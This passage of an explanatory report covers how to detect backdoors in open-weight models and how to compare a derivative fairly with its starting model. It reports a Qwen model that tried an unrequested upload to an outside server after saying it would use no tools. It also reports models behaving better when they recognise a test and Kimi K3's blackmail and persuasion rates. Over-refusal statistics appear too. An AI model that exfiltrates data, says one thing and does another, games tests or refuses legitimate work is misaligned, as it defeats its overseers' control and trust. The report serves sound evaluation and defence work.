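Here *aₗ(x)* and *bₗ(x)* are the two models' activity at layer *l* for prompt *x*. The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but wasn't trained on the trigger, so a large difference suggests that the suspect model is processing the prompt in an unusual way. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to produce large differences, which can help the evaluator find it.

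The team ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight planted backdoors. The rankings scored 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. A random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The lowest-scoring ranking was for a reconstruction of one of the "Sleeper Agents" backdoors. The method also picked up political censorship in Qwen2.5, so it could help find problems that nobody planted.

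These results are promising, but the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones. That is plausible if the trigger is about Harry Potter, but less so if it is the name of a small company's internal project.

A company testing a derivative would also need to choose the clean model carefully. The starting model might have the same backdoor as the derivative, so comparing the two might show little difference. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can avoid this by using a model from another family.

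A hidden behaviour is much easier to deal with once an evaluator knows its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of their internal activity separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and removing some features suppressed the switch. But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a company that finds them may still not know what to remove.

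### Traits that pass through harmless data

A model can also acquire a hidden trait from training data that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

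The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A likely reason is that the two have nearly the same parameters, so a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also makes its other answers more like the teacher's. A model with different parameters needs a different change to learn the same numbers, and that change doesn't produce the preference for cats.

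This matters for derivatives because a company may use its starting model to write some of the training examples, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek-R1 for MAI-DS-R1. If the starting model has an unwanted trait, those examples could reinforce it even after the company deletes every suspicious one. Examples from an unrelated model would carry less of this risk, though their visible content could still teach bad behaviour.

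Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was weak when this set was too small or too large, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the prompt. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same instructions used in training, and in 12.9% when tested with none. Without the fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

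Nief and colleagues studied preferences for things such as animals and bands, so their results don't show whether a backdoor can spread this way. They do show how a test could miss a trait, so a company should run at least some of its tests with the exact instructions it used in training and uses in its product.

### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor in a major release?

No one appears to have publicly shown that a developer deliberately put a backdoor in a major open-weight model. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found that code quality differed between customers, and *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-Coder. None of these findings shows that the differences were intentional.

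The closest public case involves another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells competing models, described it in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* in October 2026. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting a type of malicious download. The model instead looked through temporary files, checked which transfer tools were available, read the network settings and tried to upload a line of test text to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. It had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the upload.

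Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. An evaluator who ran 10,000 calls would probably have missed it. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, repeats Cohere's calculation that ten million calls a week could include up to 100 such attempts.

When Cohere gave the model the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule. This is some evidence against a backdoor that the task itself reliably triggers, because the same input should have set it off again. Cohere accepts that the model may have picked up the habit from training environments that used Alibaba's servers. Critics offered another innocent explanation, that the model was testing the kind of activity it had to detect. But Franzen notes that the rule was meant to detect a download followed by running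 a script, and the model tried an upload.

In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point then replayed the moment of the upload 64 times to test whether the destination was fixed. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A model that Alibaba had trained to send data to one address would probably have been more consistent.

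These replays started after the model had begun writing the upload command, so they don't show how often it would begin one unprompted. No one had published the same test on comparable models, so it was unclear whether the behaviour was specific to Qwen. Wes seems right to conclude that the model attempted something unsafe and that a company should restrict what it can do, but that the evidence doesn't prove a backdoor.

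The lack of a proven case is only moderately reassuring. Thousands of people have used and modified these models, and many would have a reason to publicise a backdoor if they found one. A crude backdoor that affected many users would probably have been discovered. One aimed at a single organisation might have gone unnoticed, for the same reasons that random testing would miss it.

### Does being able to inspect the weights make open models safer?

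Defenders of open-weight models can fairly reply that closed models aren't safe by default, because they could have backdoors too and outsiders can't inspect them. Microsoft's scanner needs a model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through a company's servers. Gold himself notes that a hosted service could return different code depending on the customer's country or organisation. The developer can't change a file that others have already downloaded, so researchers can examine the same copy that companies run, including with better tools in later years. This also makes planting a backdoor riskier for the developer, since it can't take back the copies that contain the evidence.

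But this advantage depends on how well the inspection works. The successes of current methods have been on much smaller models, and mostly on backdoors that researchers planted or knew about. Gold would prefer fully open-source models, whose training data and code others could check and reproduce. That would help, but someone would still have to find a few hundred poisoned documents in an enormous collection.

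Buyers of a derivative may get less of this advantage than users of the original. If the maker keeps the new weights private, buyers can inspect Kimi K3 but not SWE-2. Scanning K3 could still reveal a backdoor that SWE-2 may have inherited, but only the maker, or an outside evaluator with access to SWE-2's weights, could check whether later training had removed it or added another. Makers could solve much of this problem by scanning the final weights and publishing the results.

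Until detection improves, a company can limit the damage by controlling what an agent may do. Cornelißen recommends blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default and recording every attempted action, because Cohere noticed the upload only by looking at blocked calls. Blocking connections would stop an agent from sending files to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop a programmer from accepting a flawed login page and putting it online, so someone also has to check the code for security flaws before release. If another model checks it, that model should come from a different family, since a related model might have the same backdoor.

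## What makes a comparison between a derivative and its starting model fair?

Kimi K2.7's eight compliant runs and SWE-1.7's eight refusals measure the effect of training only if both models ran under the same conditions. The quantity to estimate is the change in a failure rate that post-training alone causes:

effect of training = F(starting model, c) − F(derivative, c)

Here *F* is the share of attempts in which a model does something it shouldn't, such as building the surveillance tool. *c* stands for everything else that could affect the result, including the harness, the host (the company running the model), the settings, the tasks and the scoring. It has to be the same in both terms, but it can easily differ because it is natural to test the starting model as downloaded and the derivative as sold.

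### Two models in two harnesses

Suppose an evaluator runs both models in a plain harness, with only basic tools and instructions, and again in the harness of the finished product. These failure rates are invented:

| | Plain harness | Product's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 60% |
| Derivative | 50% | 20% |

A company that compared the starting model's failure rate in the plain harness (90%) with its finished product's (20%) would report an improvement of 70 percentage points. But in either harness, the derivative fails 40 points less often than the starting model, so training accounts for only 40 of the 70 points. The rest comes from the harness, perhaps through an instruction to respect people's privacy.

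Customers who use the product get both improvements, so 20% is the right figure for them. A company deciding whether to pay for training needs to know how much each one contributes, because a paragraph of instructions costs almost nothing. Anyone who plans to run the derivative in other software also needs to know this, because it might fail half the time there.

If the derivative instead failed 85% of the time in the plain harness, training would have cut the failure rate by 40 points inside the product but only five outside it. This could happen when most of the training took place in a copy of the product's harness, as Composer 2's did.

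A harness can affect models differently, so an evaluator cannot always measure its effect once and subtract it from every model's score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the harnesses changed the average score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of a model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions that test whether a model just agrees with the user, however, that harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so correcting Llama 4's score by the average would have moved it in the wrong direction.

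A net improvement can also hide new failures. Suppose the invented rates for the product's harness came from 200 tasks, of which the starting model failed 120 and the derivative 40. Training might have fixed 80 tasks and broken none, or fixed 90 and broken ten. Giving both models the same tasks shows which. If *b* is the number of tasks fixed, *c* the number broken and *n* the total, then

effect = (b − c) / n

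standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

With 90 tasks fixed and ten broken, the effect is 40 points, and the 95% interval extends about eight points either way. The ten broken tasks are worth examining regardless of the average effect.

### How much can the settings change?

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 for Anzen Research, published in August 2026, shows how far a result can move when nobody has trained the model at all. He ran K3 in two configurations:

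| | Moonshot's service | Together's service |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | On | Off |
| Provider's filter | Active | None |
| Harmful behaviour in the blackmail scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the scorer |
| Attempts at persuasion on "undermining control" topics | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts at persuasion towards plainly harmful ends | 0% | 58% |
| Score for honesty under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |

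A company could have put its own name on K3, changed only the settings, and reported that the blackmail rate had fallen from 26% to 4%.

Agarwal attributes part of the gap to reasoning, but the host and the filter changed at the same time, so the audit can't show how much each contributed. Running K3 at Together with reasoning on would have helped separate their effects. Whatever the cause, he is right that a single figure for K3 would be misleading.

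Specifying "reasoning on" isn't precise enough either. According to Kimi's launch post, K3 launched with maximum thinking effort as the default, with lower levels to follow. SWE-2 has medium, high and max settings. Two levels with the same name may involve very different amounts of reasoning, so an evaluator should test each model at several levels and record how much text it produces before acting.

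Language matters just as much for political questions. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more censored in Chinese than in English. An evaluator who tested it in Chinese and an identical "derivative" in English would find an apparent improvement of about 19 points.

### The same weights on different hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models, but their services can differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. It found that services with the same model name differed in how much text they accepted and how they handled errors, among other things. A text limit could matter in a trustworthiness test because, if the host cuts off a long input, the file that reveals what the software is for may never reach the model.

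Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. In November 2025, all of Kimi K2 Thinking's tool calls (its instructions to the harness to run a tool) were correctly formatted on Moonshot's service, compared with 85% at Together and 83% at Chutes. With an earlier version of K2, Nebius produced about half as many tool calls as Moonshot. Some variation is chance. When Moonshot repeatedly tested K2 Thinking on its own service, the score for agreement on when to call a tool averaged only 76%.

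vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such difference to its cause. vLLM is a free program that many hosts use to run models. Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's service and, at first, 218 on vLLM. The main fault was that vLLM left out a marker telling the model that its turn had begun, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text. After Moonshot corrected the template that formats prompts, the number rose to about 1,000.

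A faulty host would badly distort a comparison of agents, because an agent that can't call its email tool can't send a user's files to a stranger. If the starting model ran on a faulty host and the derivative on a good one, the starting model would look safer than it is, and the training would look less effective than it was. Giving both models some harmless tasks with the same tools would reveal the problem.

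The "exact starting version" includes the chat template as well as the weights. Moonshot fixed the template after releasing K2, so two people who downloaded the model a few months apart could have run the same weights on differently formatted prompts.

Results from Moonshot's official service also depend on more than the weights. The service tidies up earlier tool calls before the model reads them, and it prevents the model from calling tools that the request doesn't list. An evaluator who used that service for the starting model and a private server for the derivative would be comparing these added features as well as the models.

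Wrong sampling settings are another common fault. One such setting is *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to misused settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 on its own service when the model reasons. It also publishes checks that hosts can run, including one that uses long maths answers because they reveal damage from quantisation that short tests miss.

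A derivative and its starting model should be tested at the same numerical precision, because precision can change the results. Perplexity found that storing its model in 8 bits brought back refusals. Matching precision may be awkward for newer models. Together ran K3 in the 4-bit format Moonshot released it in, while Cognition used a different 4-bit format to train SWE-2. If the two models can't run at the same precision, the evaluator should at least test the starting model at two levels to see how much precision affects the results.

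### Does the verdict depend on the test?

Even when the settings are identical, the choice of test requests can determine whether a derivative looks safer than its starting model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems made it safer on the requests from SORRY-Bench but less safe on those from BeaverTails-Intent.

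The judge model can also mark incoherent answers as unsafe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. But models trained this way often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety.

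The format of the questions also matters. In Gringras's study, replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones on the same subjects changed the results by roughly 5 to 20 points on most of the tests. Part of the change came from the scoring, since a judge model marked the open answers and a program marked the multiple-choice ones. Detecting refusals with a keyword list instead of a judge model would have changed four of five findings and reversed some of them.

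Using the same judge for both models removes only the errors that affect them equally. If the derivative writes short answers and the starting model writes long ones, the judge can still score one of them unfairly. A person therefore needs to read a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

### Can an older model's score serve as the baseline?

To save time, a company might reuse a published score for the previous version of a starting model instead of testing the current one. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores carry over from one version to the next in *The Moving Target*. They ran three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety.

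From one generation to the next, scores moved by 8.0 points on average. To see how much of this could be noise, the researchers simulated models whose true scores never changed, and got an average movement of 2.2 points. Nineteen of the 40 scores fell. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%. Differences in size don't explain the result, because the average movement was still 7.7 points among generations with the same number of parameters.

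The study's models have at most 12 billion parameters, all the questions are in English, and the researchers ran every model in 4-bit form. Four of the five tests are non-standard versions. The safety tests include yes-or-no questions about whether a model should refuse a request, and their answers may not predict whether it would. So the 8.0-point figure probably doesn't apply to Kimi. But much larger models, with longer and more varied post-training, are unlikely to be more stable.

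Kimi K2.7's 87% is therefore no baseline for SWE-2. An evaluator would have to run Kimi K3 on the same tasks.

### Better scores without better behaviour

Even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead if training raised the score without much improving the behaviour. This can happen in at least three ways, and each needs its own control.

A company that trains a model for trustworthiness and then tests it for that, as Cognition did, may have changed only how the model handles requests like the training examples. A test made up of similar requests would not show whether the change extends to other kinds.

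A fair comparison includes test questions on topics and in languages that were kept out of the training data altogether. Setting aside random questions isn't enough, because a question about face recognition at a protest may closely resemble a training example. Someone outside the training team could instead reserve whole subjects, such as screening tenants by ethnicity, and whole languages, such as Arabic, for testing. If the failure rate falls by 40 points on the subjects used in training but only five on the reserved ones, most of the improvement doesn't carry over to new subjects.

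Even this may not catch everything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how models respond to tests, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests, though their reasoning never mentioned being tested. A company could cause this by accident if its training text included many articles about AI evaluation.

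A derivative that refuses more requests of every kind will fail fewer tests of harmful compliance, even if its judgment hasn't improved. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests, and that this rate had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata, which refused the most harmless requests, still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. These results show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of good judgment, but because they compare different models, they don't rule out that making one model refuse more would reduce its harmful compliance.

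The control is a legitimate request to match each harmful one, with the same tools, files and vocabulary. A program that matches protesters' faces to a student database could be paired with one that matches conference guests to photographs they submitted for their badges. A simple measure of judgment is

J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on legitimate requests

Suppose, with invented figures again, that a starting model refuses 10% of harmful requests and 2% of legitimate ones, so *J* is 8 points. If a derivative refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones, *J* rises to 75. If it instead refuses 72% of legitimate requests, *J* is still 8, and the training has not made it better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. The evaluator should report both rates as well as *J*, because legitimate requests are far more common and even a small increase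 in refusing them could affect many customers.

Refusals also need finer categories than yes and no. According to *open models open harnesses open security*, OpenAI's Codex mapped out possible attacks before it stopped in the OpenWorker security review, while Anthropic's Claude Code would have switched to a less capable model. A test that recorded only the final answer could count Codex's response as compliance and attribute Claude Code's to the wrong model. Booz Allen could score less than a third of its runs because of refusals, so how an evaluator treats them can matter more than any other choice.

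**Recognising the test.** A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused in about 80% of runs in which they identified the test as a safety test, and much less often when they identified it as a capability test. The link isn't necessarily causal, because a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal.

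Direct experiments disagree on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one team edited models' reasoning to add or remove this thought and saw little effect on their behaviour. Another team found that the thought raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on a set of security questions. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may instead comply more readily if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. K3 mentioned being tested in 91% of Agarwal's blackmail runs on Together's service, and still behaved harmfully in about a quarter of them.

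For a comparison, the main danger is that the two models notice tests at different rates. If a model notices a test with probability *a*, its overall failure rate is

F = a × F(noticing) + (1 − a) × F(not noticing)

Suppose the starting model and the derivative both fail 20% of the time when they detect that they are being tested and 60% of the time when they don't. If the starting model detects the test a quarter of the time and the derivative three-quarters of the time, their failure rates on the test are 50% and 30%. The derivative's rate is 20 points lower, but on ordinary work, where there is no test to detect, both models fail 60% of the time.

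The numbers above are invented, but training can change how often models detect that they are being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Mentions of being tested appeared roughly twice as often in the later version's outputs. Coding derivatives go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so their makers should expect a similar effect.

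Searching the models' reasoning for such remarks is an incomplete check. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a certain style of Python code more often when a task looked like a test. When they removed every mention of testing from one model's reasoning, the model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

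A better control is to give each task in two versions. One uses a real project, with its clutter and history, and the other has obvious signs of a test, such as an invented company and a folder with three neat files. If the derivative behaves much better in the obvious version and the starting model doesn't, the training has probably taught it to recognise tests. Evaluators should report the result from the realistic version. They should still count remarks about testing in both models, and note whether those remarks describe a test of safety or of ability.

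### What can outsiders test?

Outsiders can download Kimi K3 and run it in any harness. They can't do this with SWE-2, which Cognition offers through its own Devin products. So an outside evaluator can easily test the starting model in a plain harness and the derivative in the product's harness. In the invented example these results are 90% and 20%, and comparing them gives training too much credit.

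Cognition can fill in the other two cells, and it has compared SWE-2 with K3 on coding tests. But Cognition is then designing, running and reporting a test of its own model. The results may be right, but readers can't rule out selective reporting or a mistake in the host or the scoring. Agarwal published his logs, so others can check his audit for mistakes.

A maker could solve much of this without releasing its weights. It could let an outside evaluator test the derivative without the product's harness and run the starting model inside that harness. Both would cost little compared with training the model. If it won't do that, it could fix the study design in advance, as Gringras did by publicly registering his study before running it, and then publish its tasks, scoring rules and full transcripts.

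Customers can still learn a good deal on their own by testing only the product. They can check whether it writes weaker code for a Tibetan charity than for a Bhutanese one, or compare its responses to harmful requests with its responses to similar legitimate ones. Neither test requires the starting model, because all the answers being compared come from the product. These tests can't show whether post-training helped, but a customer deciding whether to use the product may not need to know that.

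### A minimal protocol

A developer or an outside evaluator with access to both models could follow these steps:

1. **Decide what counts as a failure before running anything.** Write down the scoring rules, the smallest change that would matter, and the number of tasks needed to detect it, using the same kind of calculation as for vulnerable code. Treat full compliance, partial compliance, refusal, a block by a filter and a technical fault as separate outcomes.

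2. **Record the exact versions.** For the starting model, this means the weights, the prompt template and the date of download. For the derivative, test the version that customers use, at the precision they use.

3. **Write the tasks in pairs.** About 200 harmful tasks, each with a legitimate twin, would be a reasonable start. Base them on real projects, and add obviously test-like versions of some. Someone outside the training team should reserve at least a quarter of the subjects and one or two languages before training begins.

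4. **Check the hosts.** Run both models on the same machines if possible. Give them harmless tasks that use every tool, and fix any faults before continuing.

5. **Run both models in both harnesses.** Use the same tasks, languages and sampling settings, with added filters off. Try more than one level of reasoning. With 400 tasks, two models, two harnesses and three attempts at each task, one level takes 4,800 runs. An evaluator who can't afford that should cut the plain harness first, and keep both models in the product's harness.

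6. **Run the product as sold.** Turn its filters back on and repeat the tasks with the derivative. Report this result separately, because it describes what customers get and says little about training.

7. **Score the answers blind.** Remove the models' names before the judge model sees the answers, and the customers' names too if the test is about code security. Have a person read at least 50 answers from each model, and use a second judge to see whether the conclusion changes.

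8. **Report each risk separately.** For each one, give the change in failure rate in both harnesses, with an interval, and list the tasks that only the derivative failed. Add the refusal rate on legitimate tasks, the results for reserved subjects and languages, and the gap between realistic and test-like versions.

9. **Let someone else check it.** Publish the settings, the transcripts and a sample of the tasks, and keep the remaining tasks private so that nobody can train on them. Repeat the whole comparison when the maker moves to a new starting model or substantially retrains the derivative.
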